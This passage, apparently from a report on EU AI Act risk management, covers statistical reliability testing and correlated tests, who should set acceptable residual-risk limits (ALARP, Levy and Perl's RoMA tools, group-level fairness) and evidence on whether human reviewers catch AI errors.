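Choosing the better of two controls can take fewer tests than showing that either meets the limit, provided that both are tested on the same calls. Suppose a retrained version misses 15 calls and option B misses 20. If option B misses the same 15 calls and five more, the results differ on only five calls, and the retrained version does better on all five. If the two were equally good, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But if they have only five misses in common, the retrained version does better on 15 calls and worse on 10, and a lead at least that large would occur by chance 21% of the time. The provider can tell these cases apart only if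 it keeps the result for each call as well as the totals.

### What the calculation assumes

All these figures assume the tests are independent. Ten recordings of people reporting the same fire are closer to one test than to ten, and so are ten frames from one second of video. In the worst case, 2,995 recordings from 300 incidents are worth only 300 tests and would support a failure rate of one in 100 instead of one in 1,000.

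The calculation also assumes a random sample of real use, so a provider that has deliberately added whispering callers to its test sample can't use the raw total in the formula.

Another assumption is that the system stays the same throughout testing. If the provider corrects a fault after test 2,000, the earlier passes belong to a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, so only a long run after the repair can restore confidence. This matters especially for retraining, which can change the system's response to any input. A provider that adopts a new control after the first round of tests should therefore restart the count.

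Finally, the person or program that judges whether a test failed must be reliable. If the judge misses one failure in five at random, the provider needs about 3,740 tests instead of 2,995. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) pessimistically assume that every wrong label hides a failure, and add the rate of wrong labels to the failure rate. With this approach, a provider with one wrong label in 1,000 can't show a failure rate below one in 1,000, however many tests it runs.

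### When more passes add no confidence

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when an assessor can't rule out that test results depend on each other. Its example is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system's software-based primary part had a target of at most one failure per 1,000 demands, and its hardwired secondary part had a target of at most one per 10,000. If tests are independent, showing with 99% confidence that the secondary part meets its target requires 46,050 demands without a failure.

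Salako and Zhao used conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then updates these probabilities with the results. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 75% sure that the rate is below one in 100,000". Given those beliefs and the test results, the method then finds the lowest possible confidence that the system meets the target.

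The model has two unknowns, the failure probability x and the probability λ that a failure follows directly after another failure. The chance of passing n tests in a row is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1)

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ equals 1, the chance of passing is 1 − x for any number of tests. A system with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would then have a 99.9% chance of passing every test, whether there were ten or ten million. This could happen if every test case is easy, or if the software that checks the results has stopped recording failures.

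Salako and Zhao assumed a 5% prior belief that test results are positively correlated, meaning that failures tend to come together and so do passes. As failure-free tests accumulated, the assessor's conservative confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. It fell because a system that fails once in 100,000 times would almost certainly have failed somewhere in several million independent tests. After several million passes, a low but real failure rate is therefore no longer a good explanation, and the best remaining one is that something is wrong with the tests.

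A second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), adds the possibility that the system has no faults at all. Passing tests then can't destroy confidence, because a perfect system would also pass them, but it can't raise confidence above a ceiling. An assessor who is initially 70% sure that the system is perfect and has a 5% belief that test results are positively correlated can never exceed about 93% conservative confidence that the system meets the target. If the belief in correlation is 30%, confidence stays at 70% no matter how many tests the system passes.

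A few failures can help the assessor become confident in the system. If the system fails once and then passes a long series of tests, λ can't be 1, because the system would have kept failing. Confidence can then grow towards certainty, although each extra failure greatly increases the number of tests required. Failures don't help in this way if the assessor's initial belief in correlation is too strong compared with the belief that the system is very reliable.

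A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the bound they support on a system's failure rate. Salako and Zhao consider a system that can't be perfect and has passed 100,000 tests. They calculate that if the tests are independent, the 99% confidence bound is about one failure in 21,000. With a prior probability of only 0.35% that the results are positively correlated, the bound rises to one in ten.

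That last figure is a worst case, not an estimate of the system's failure rate, because the method puts all of the assessor's doubt on the most damaging form of correlation. It can guide the provider's next step by showing that, after tens of thousands of passes, checking the tests themselves is more useful than collecting further passes. For example, the provider could take a few dozen calls that an older version is known to miss, run them through that version, and see whether the test software records the misses.

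### Failures outside the intended scope

Even a perfect random sample from the intended conditions contains no information about inputs from elsewhere. Kläs and colleagues therefore split the failure probability into two parts. If q is the share of real inputs that fall outside the intended scope and f is the failure rate within it, then

total failure rate ≤ f × (1 − q) + q

The second term is q because the formula assumes that the system fails on every input from outside. This assumption is pessimistic, but nobody can draw a representative sample of the inputs the designers left out.

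One example is a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. It may overlook at most two signs in 1,000 (0.2%) without giving a warning, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. If the car never leaves the intended scope, the component must overlook fewer than 149 of 100,000 test images. Some signs may be outside the scope, for instance because the car has crossed into France or the design of the sign has changed. If 0.05% of signs are, the share of in-scope signs that the component may overlook falls from 0.2% to about 0.15%.

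Controls that operate while the car is driving can recover some of this. In the example, the component marks some of its own doubtful answers, and the tests support a claim that it catches at least 30% of its failures, which raises the limit to about 0.21%. A GPS check that stops the system from being used abroad raises it to about 0.25%. Kläs and colleagues would leave more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs out of the calculation, because measuring how often these work would again require a representative sample from outside the scope.

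The formula also sets a minimum for the total failure rate that the provider can claim. If q is 0.05%, that minimum is one in 2,000, even for a component that never fails within its scope. More test images can't lower it, so the provider has to reduce q or detect more of the inputs from outside the scope. The estimate of q comes mainly from usage data and expert judgment, so the calculated failure rate can depend heavily on a number that wasn't measured in testing.

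### Why testing alone can't show extreme reliability

In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli at NASA, and Littlewood and Strigini in London and Pisa, argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software meets the strictest safety requirements.

Some systems need very low failure rates. Civil airliners, for example, are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this still leaves about a 10% chance that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will have one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive.

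Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with no prior beliefs who has seen a system run for t hours without a failure should expect a 50% chance of another t hours without one. To expect a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would need to have already watched the system run that long without one, which would take about 114,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, it takes 114 years to see a single failure with 10,000 copies running.

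The tests can't run much faster than real use. For a flight computer that receives ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli put the expected test time at 1.14 million years. The same test rig would need only 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, but computers that control machines in real time rarely receive so few inputs.

Finding and repairing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and later repairs improve reliability less and less. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

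Redundancy doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to observe the combined system for as long as they would a single program.

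A good record of past projects adds only a little confidence. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten and nothing else is known about it, its chance of succeeding the next time is 11/12, or about 92%.

The conclusion follows if all these premises hold, but it is easy to apply too widely. Many high-risk AI systems have thresholds of one in 100 or one in 1,000, and a computer can replay their inputs quickly. At a tenth of a second per call, replaying 46,050 emergency calls takes about 77 minutes. It is harder for the provider to obtain that many representative recordings with reliable labels. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) similarly argues that software developers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk when they could measure reliability. The argument from the 1990s applies fully to AI components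 that control machines continuously and could kill someone.

Self-driving cars are the best-known case. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its developer would need 275 million test miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press article on a RAND Corporation study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over 12 years to cover that distance. The study itself, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, puts the distance needed to demonstrate reliability at hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles. It concludes that test drives alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

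### Four replies

Assessors know something about a system before they test it, including how its developers worked, what reviewers found and how similar systems have performed. Conservative Bayesian inference can be used to calculate how far this knowledge reduces the number of tests needed. If the tests are independent, an assessor who is already 75% sure that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 needs about 38,800 failure-free tests to be 99% confident that it is below one in 10,000, compared with 46,050 without that belief. An assessor who is 95% sure needs about 18,300. The assessor has to justify the initial belief, and the reduction is too small to make up for a shortfall of several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million-hour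 figure before testing starts.

Another reply is simulation, which GlobalSpec lists among the RAND study's suggestions, along with accelerated testing, scenario tests and pilot studies. A simulator can produce a billion miles cheaply, but they measure how often the car fails in the simulator. If the simulated pedestrians never hesitate at the kerb, the test can't show how the car treats people who do, however many miles it covers. The limit resembles the one for wrong labels, because the provider can't support a claim that the failure rate is lower than the rate at which the simulator gives misleading results. The templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) therefore include the strengths and weaknesses of different kinds of simulation.

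Rare-event sampling reduces the number of tests by concentrating them where failures are likely. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van once in 10,000 miles. If it passes 2,995 varied tests of this situation, its failure rate there is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, which amounts to less than one such failure in 10 million miles. Random driving would take about 30 million miles to show the same. The calculation needs a good estimate of how often the situation occurs, and it doesn't cover dangers the testers haven't thought of.

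Large fleets can eventually collect many more miles than test programs, but only after release, when the evidence can still support a later version or a wider operating domain. When the RAND study appeared, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. The 200 million miles in the driverless-taxi example are good evidence about injuries. Deaths are much rarer, so even 200 million miles without one would give only 89% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The company will also have updated its software many times over that distance, so the miles don't all belong to the same system.

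Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing a system's surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time didn't allow assessors to assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, whatever its developers claimed, which led designers to add separate safety mechanisms. A manufacturer whose AI component stops a press when a hand comes too close could likewise add a mechanical guard. Suppose the target is that both fail together no more than once in ten million times. If the guard fails once in 1,000 times, and its failures are independent of the component's, the component can fail up to once in 10,000 times, a rate the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer would still have to show that a single event, such as a power cut, doesn't disable both.

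## Who decides what residual risk is acceptable

The press manufacturer could work out how reliable its AI component had to be because it already had a target of at most one joint failure in ten million. Without that target, it could have measured the component's failure rate precisely and still not known whether to add a guard. Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", but the phrase does not specify who judges this or by what standard.

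### Why a test can't supply its own criterion

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk evaluation as comparing risk analysis results with criteria set at the planning stage. Suppose the emergency-call system misses 4% of urgent calls. Without a limit on missed calls, that figure is no reason either to release the system or to add a control. It is a reason to release the system if the limit is 5%, but to add a control if the limit is 3%.

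The limit on acceptable residual risk is a judgment about how much harm people should have to put up with, so more testing doesn't produce it. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, 2026) call acceptance thresholds "techno-normative" choices, because a number that looks technical determines which errors count and who bears the risk.

A provider can hide the choice of how much risk is acceptable by deriving the limit from a pilot. If its system misses 3.8% of calls in the pilot and the provider then adopts a limit of 4%, it has set the limit before the official test, as Article 9(8) requires, but the limit only reflects how the system already performs.

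### Four yardsticks for one system

Suppose a control room receives 10,000 urgent calls a year and one in 20 missed urgent calls leads to serious harm. The provider has adopted option B, which sends uncertain calls to a dispatcher, and is considering two further controls.

| Controls | Urgent calls missed per year | People seriously harmed | Added cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option B | 400 | 20 | |
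| Option B and retraining | 300 | 15 | €200,000 |
| The same, plus a second person listening to every call | 100 | 5 | A further €5 million |

If the provider must reduce risk *as far as possible*, it needs both controls, because both are possible. EU law on medical devices uses this standard but does not require measures that would worsen the ratio of benefit to risk. For example, a manufacturer need not lower the power of an electrosurgical instrument so far that the instrument stops working. Likewise, the provider could leave out the second listener if listening twice delayed the answers so much that more callers came to harm. Cost would not be a valid reason to leave the listener out.

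British workplace safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. An employer may omit a control only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Retraining costs €40,000 for each serious harm it prevents, and the second listener costs €500,000. If preventing one such harm is worth €200,000, a plain cost-benefit test would require the provider to pay for retraining but not for the listener. Under ALARP, the provider would have to pay for the listener too, unless a cost of 2.5 times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate. In British practice, the greater the risk, the larger the disproportion must be before an employer may omit a control.

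The provider could also compare the system with what people have now. If dispatchers without the system overlook 5% of urgent calls, option B is at least as safe as present practice. If the standard is instead an experienced dispatcher who has time to listen and misses only 2%, the provider needs the second listener. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark, and French railway engineers compare new systems with existing ones. Such a comparison is easy to explain to the public, but it carries over the faults of present practice. If dispatchers have always served second-language callers badly, the system may do the same.

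Civil aviation's one-in-a-billion requirement is *a fixed numerical limit*. Under a 4% limit, option B would just pass if its true miss rate matched its test result. A fixed limit is the easiest standard to test against, but it gives a provider that meets it no reason to retrain the system, even though retraining would prevent five serious harms a year quite cheaply.

### The legal debate over "acceptable"

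The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argues that this was unworkable because a provider can always add one more measure, and it draws its evidence from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard that treated the phrase as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and the standard's drafters then clarified that manufacturers could not take economic considerations into account. An association of the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk". One piece of advice to manufacturers was to keep the cost analysis in a separate document.

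These reports show that the rule confused people and encouraged some to conceal their reasoning, but not that devices became less safe or that manufacturers spent too much on safety. The argument is more convincing when it claims that standards bodies and leading companies ended up deciding how much risk was acceptable, even though the rule seemed to leave no room for judgment. Manufacturers needed a point at which they could stop reducing risk, and they used the "state of the art", which in practice meant roughly what the industry already did.

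Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's version, under which risks had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". They took the meaning of "reasonable" from negligence law, where courts consider how likely and severe a harm would be, what precautions would cost and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. They conceded that companies would tend to resolve doubts in their own favour. They therefore wanted the law to give more weight to risk than to cost, suggested ALARP as a compromise, and asked for regulators and affected groups to take part in the judgment.

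The adopted Act follows them only partly. Article 9(5) uses Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" for design measures, but it leaves out "reasonably" and a reference to involving experts and external stakeholders.

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, nevertheless reads the adopted text as a form of ALARP. On this reading, a provider must keep reducing risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate. The acceptable level falls as technology improves, so a bias that nobody can yet remove may be acceptable now and unacceptable in three years. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible", which survives in Article 15(4), as equivalent to ALARP, which is hard to defend because the Commission rejected that equivalence for medical devices. His reading of Article 9(5) is more plausible. Although the article does not mention gross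 disproportion, its strict duty to make feasible design changes, softened by the "appropriate balance" in Article 9(4), comes close to ALARP.

Article 9 does not mention the ratio of benefit to risk, whereas the medical device rules expressly do. Under an economic reading, providers could still weigh the two and stop adding controls earlier. They would add a control only if it prevented more harm than it cost, and then weigh the remaining risk against the system's usefulness to society. A diagnostic tool could therefore carry more risk than a program that awards staff bonuses. This reading has some support, since Article 1 lists innovation among the Act's aims, and *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes the objective of the whole approach as a balance between the benefits of AI and the protection of people. But legislators struck that balance for the whole law,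 and this doesn't entitle each provider to decide the balance for its own system.

The economic approach also uses a rule from company law, under which courts don't second-guess a director's business decision if the director acted in good faith and on sufficient information. This would protect providers from hindsight bias, since judges who know that a disaster happened tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. However, the rule was made for decisions about a company's own affairs. Unlike shareholders, an emergency caller didn't choose to invest and doesn't share in the profits. Courts could reasonably allow for hindsight bias and still examine whether the risk limit was defensible.

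### What the draft standard leaves to providers

The draft standard prEN 18228 requires providers to choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so it won't settle this debate. CEN-CENELEC put the policy for setting these criteria under management responsibilities and added an annex on objective evidence for them. Such evidence can support a claim that dispatchers alone overlook 5% of urgent calls, but not a claim that 5% is tolerable. Public consultation on the draft ended in Germany on 11 November 2026, so the text may still change. But as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, European standards bodies usually avoid hard normative questions. The researchers expect the separate standard on accuracy to give procedures and leave the choice of thresholds to providers and, ultimately, enforcement authorities.

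The draft contains separate processes for setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. Providers will need both. If ten separate hazards each cause the system to miss 0.5% of urgent calls, each may look acceptable, but together they cause it to miss up to 5%.

An authority can at least make the provider explain why it accepts the remaining risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for providers of hiring software, including how they define acceptable residual risk and why they consider the risk from each hazard acceptable. A provider that has copied its competitors will find the second question much harder to answer than the first.

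### The proposal that an authority set the limit

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that a public authority should decide what risk is acceptable. In their view, the Act requires acceptable risk without quantifying it, engineering can't supply the number, and developers shouldn't choose it themselves. In the first of their two stages, the authority sets the highest permitted failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations within which the system must stay reliable, ε. For a braking camera, ε might cover glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. The authority publishes both before the test so that people affected by the system can contest them.

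In the second stage, the developer uses two statistical tools to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the threshold δ. The tools require the system's confidence scores but no access to its internal workings, so an outside body could repeat the test.

RoMA, the first tool, examines one input at a time:

1. It creates many random variations of the input within ε, such as a photograph of a pedestrian with different amounts of glare.
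2. For each variation, it records the highest confidence score that the system gives to any wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them and checks again.
4. It uses the curve to calculate how likely a random variation is to push a wrong answer's score over the threshold for an error.

Suppose RoMA makes 1,000 variations of the photograph. The highest wrong score averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the system makes an error if that score exceeds 0.50. That threshold is five standard deviations above the average, so the curve gives an error probability of about three in ten million, even though none of the 1,000 variations came close to an error.

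gRoMA extends this to a whole category, such as "pedestrian". It draws random photographs from the category, keeps those that the system classifies correctly, runs RoMA on each and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.

### What the tools assume

RoMA gets such small probabilities from so few variations by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve far beyond the observed range. With 1,000 scores, no statistical check can confirm the curve's shape five standard deviations out, because there are no scores there. A narrow band of glare that blinds the camera could go unnoticed. Levy and Perl acknowledge this danger. They also acknowledge that language models' scores often fail the check for a bell curve when the variations are typing errors.

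The evidence for RoMA comes from cases where researchers could calculate the true answer. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities. In a test of typing errors, its estimate of the share of harmless variations was 94.44%, and the true share was 94.61%. These results are impressive for failures that happen about one time in 20, but they are weak evidence about ones that happen once in a billion.

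gRoMA's sampling margin raises another problem. To keep the margin below t with 99% confidence, the developer needs at least ln(100)/(2t²) photographs. For a limit of one in 1,000, that is 2.3 million, even if every photograph gets a perfect result. For the limit of one in a billion that Levy and Perl use in their braking example, it is 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million photographs a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl note that the formula is conservative and count it as an advantage that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but for this limit the calculation shows that they can't run the test.

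The example also takes its limit from aviation, where it applies to each hour of operation. It compares that limit with a failure rate per altered photograph, which would have to be far lower. Because gRoMA discards photographs that the system initially gets wrong, a camera that overlooks 3% of pedestrians in clear daylight could still get an excellent score. The certificate would show how stable the correct answers are, which is only part of the true failure rate. Levy and Perl report no measurements for the braking system, so the example illustrates the procedure without testing it.

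An authority could still set a limit and let providers use ordinary random tests and confidence bounds to show that they meet it, so these objections don't apply to the first stage.

### Objections to a public limit

No single limit can suit every high-risk system, and Levy and Perl want a separate limit for each context of use. But aviation authorities deal with a fairly small range of aircraft and failures, while the AI Act covers everything from exam grading to infusion pumps. Even two control rooms using the same emergency-call system might need different limits if a missed caller waits two minutes in one and 20 in the other.

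An authority could avoid much of this difficulty by limiting the rate of harm instead of the rate of error. Suppose it allows one serious harm per 1,000 urgent calls. The system could then miss 2% of urgent calls if one missed call in 20 leads to serious harm, or 5% if one in 50 does. The provider would have to show with evidence how often missed calls lead to serious harm, but it would no longer choose how much harm is acceptable.

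Providers usually know more than authorities about their systems, so it makes sense to involve them in defining the input range, as Levy and Perl suggest. But that knowledge doesn't justify letting them set the limit on residual risk. Knowing that a system misses 4% of calls, and that reducing this to 3% would cost €200,000, doesn't make anyone better at deciding whether callers should bear the extra risk. Providers also have an interest in where the limit is set. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, to avoid falling behind OpenAI. An authority could require providers to disclose what each further reduction in risk would cost, and then set the limit itself.

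Public bodies have interests too. British police chiefs chose a face-matching threshold that gave them more leads, and the people at risk of a false match had no say. The authority that sets limits should therefore not also use the system. The Commission might set limits under the Act, which lets it issue common specifications where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. When Levy and Perl wrote, no major jurisdiction had fixed failure rates of this kind for AI.

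The objection from fundamental rights is more serious. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, point out that rights violations are hard to quantify, unlike the physical harms that earlier EU risk laws covered. Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, fear that mixing product safety with fundamental rights will provide too little of both kinds of protection.

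If the objection meant that no right may ever depend on a rate, it would rule out speed limits, which allow some deaths in exchange for mobility. The Act also balances rights against purposes. Gasiola and colleagues note, for example, that it bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

The objection is much stronger against treatment that the law forbids outright. A hiring program that wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in 100 through scattered errors may be acceptable, but a program that rejects one in 1,000 because she is pregnant isn't, even though its error rate is ten times lower. Teichmann similarly expects systematic discrimination to count as an unacceptable residual risk. A numerical limit therefore suits accidental errors, but for forbidden treatment the provider needs a criterion that the system fails if it shows any pattern of such treatment.

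### A low average risk concentrated in one group

Some unequal risks fall between these two cases, because nobody intends them and the average looks good. Levy and Perl calculate total risk by multiplying the failure probability in each condition by how often the condition occurs, then adding the results. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 urgent calls come from deaf people who type through a relay service. The system could miss all 50, and 348 of the other 9,950, and still meet a limit of 4%. The smaller the group, the higher its failure rate can be without the total exceeding the limit. Levy and Perl exclude fairness from what their certificate covers, so limiting these unequal risks would require a separate rule.

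Applying the same limit to every group, as Wiesbrock proposes, is the obvious remedy, but it can backfire. Suppose the rates are as follows:

| | Relay callers missed | Other callers missed | Total missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers alone | 10% | 5% | About 503 |
| With the system | 8% | 2% | 203 |

The system fails a 4% limit on the miss rate for relay callers. But if the provider withholds the system, about 300 more urgent calls will be missed each year, including one from a relay caller. The system lowers the miss rate for both relay callers and other callers, though the rate for relay callers goes from twice that of other callers to four times.

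That is a reason not to reject the system automatically, but it doesn't make 8% acceptable. Suppose a special model for typed calls would cost €100,000 a year and reduce the number of relay calls missed each year from four to two. At one serious harm per 20 missed calls, it would prevent one serious harm every ten years, at a cost of €1 million. That is five times the value of €200,000 used above, so a provider applying ALARP to the total could argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate. The cost per harm prevented is so high largely because the group is small. By the same reasoning, the provider could reject almost every control that helps only a minority.

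ALARP can prevent this because, as Teichmann explains, it includes an upper zone of risks that are intolerable whatever the benefits. If the authority sets the boundary of that zone at a miss rate of 4% for any group, the provider must pay for the special model, which lowers the miss rate for relay callers to exactly 4%. Below the boundary, costs again count in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The draft standard might be a suitable place for such a rule, since it explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026).

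If no feasible control gets the group below the boundary, someone has to choose between an unequal improvement and none. A survey of all callers would be a poor guide, because only one urgent call in 200 comes through the relay service. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes social acceptance of a risk from its ethical acceptability. Here, most callers could easily accept a risk that they don't bear, even if it is ethically unacceptable. The authority should consult the relay callers separately. They may well prefer a miss rate of 8% to one of 10%, but they would be entitled to ask what the provider had tried before it settled for 8%.

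## Testing with users and in real-world conditions

A limit on missed urgent calls protects callers only if it applies to the whole process from receiving a call to sending an ambulance, including the screen that shows the software's output and the dispatcher who reads it. A provider that has tested only the software doesn't know how often the control room as a whole would miss an urgent call.

### The model, the product and its users

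To test the model, the provider runs recordings through the trained network and compares the scores with the right answers. To test the product, it runs the complete software, including the code that applies the threshold and marks a call as urgent on the screen. To test the product with its users, it has dispatchers take calls with the software in front of them and records what they do.

A model may score a whispering caller correctly while the product shows the mark ten seconds too late. Even if the mark appears in time, a dispatcher who has seen forty false alarms that evening may ignore it, a problem that only a test with dispatchers would reveal.

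A control that relies on a person, such as review or override, has no effect until that person acts. For option B in the emergency-call example, a model test can show how many uncertain calls the system would pass to dispatchers, and a product test can show whether those calls reach the right screen. But the provider has to test the dispatchers themselves to learn how many of the urgent calls they catch.

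Dispatchers can do such a test in a training room with replayed calls, where the provider can plant errors without endangering anyone. A live control room adds night shifts, real callers and colleagues who interrupt, but it also brings legal conditions and real risks.

### The argument for human oversight

Providers use human oversight as a risk control because they expect reviewers to catch some of the system's errors. For this to work, a reviewer must see the faulty case, have time to examine it, recognize that the output is wrong, and act on that judgment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which signs of a problem must be available in time and the overseer must notice them, interpret them correctly, and be able to intervene.

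Suppose reviewers see 90% of the wrong outputs, have time to examine 90% of those, recognise 60% of the errors they examine and act on 80% of the ones they recognise. They then correct 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 39% of the errors. A provider that measured only how often reviewers act on a recognised error would estimate that they correct 80%, about twice the true share.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on human oversight and found that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, Green argued, because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Green would require agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. Walter (2023) similarly argued, in a policy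 brief on the draft AI Act, that the law should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the given case.

### Whether reviewers see the faulty cases and have time for them

Many systems send a person only the outputs with low confidence scores. Yorke's experiment showed how easily a configuration change can disable such a rule. The rule can also work fairly well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers sent people 122 test items on which the AI had low confidence, and the AI had answered 76 of them wrongly. But no such rule can send a reviewer the errors that the system makes with high confidence.

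The best recent evidence that human review can work comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an assistant for court cases in which a debt buyer sues and the debtor doesn't respond. It checks the documents against seven legal requirements and links each recommendation to the passage it relies on. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more requirements correctly and took about a quarter less time. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them.

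The students worked from an explicit checklist and had up to ten minutes per case, while attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four. Even without the assistant, the students rejected 8 of 11 cases with defects that should have prevented a judgment. The court had rejected none of a random sample of more than 90 real requests, although six had such defects. The study is therefore good evidence about review with ten minutes and a checklist, but the assistant might not help as much in four minutes, as Worledge and colleagues acknowledge. A provider that wants to rely on review should test it with the time reviewers will actually have, or make the longer time a condition of use.

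### Whether reviewers recognise errors and act on them

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In 2025, each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions given to half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

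The average understates the damage, because if the doctors did equally well on the three sound cases, they lost about 28 points on each flawed one. Only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some probably never read the planted errors. Training for deployers is among the controls that Article 9(5) lists, but the errors clearly still had a large effect on these trained doctors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

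In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a defect that passed all the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, and most of their checks were too generic to have exposed the fault. A provider therefore can't test whether human oversight works by asking reviewers if they were paying attention.

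A test should record the reviewer's final decision as well as their opinion of the AI's output, because recognising an error is different from correcting it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, but they revised their own ratings about as rarely after planted errors (21%) as after correct outputs (17%). This is weaker evidence than it seems that experts failed to act on errors they noticed, since an expert who rejects the AI's rating may be right to keep their own.

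Most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, and these tasks usually contain many errors. In the medical trial, half of the suggestions shown to the doctors who received planted errors were wrong. In the emergency-call test, by contrast, 40 of the 8,940 calls the system left unflagged were urgent, so a dispatcher checking those calls would find about one error in every 224. People who rarely find errors may well stop looking. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described becoming "mindless" once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. Laboratory results could therefore overstate how well human review works, and a provider should include at least some sessions in which errors are as rare as in real use.

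### Overseers and discriminatory advice

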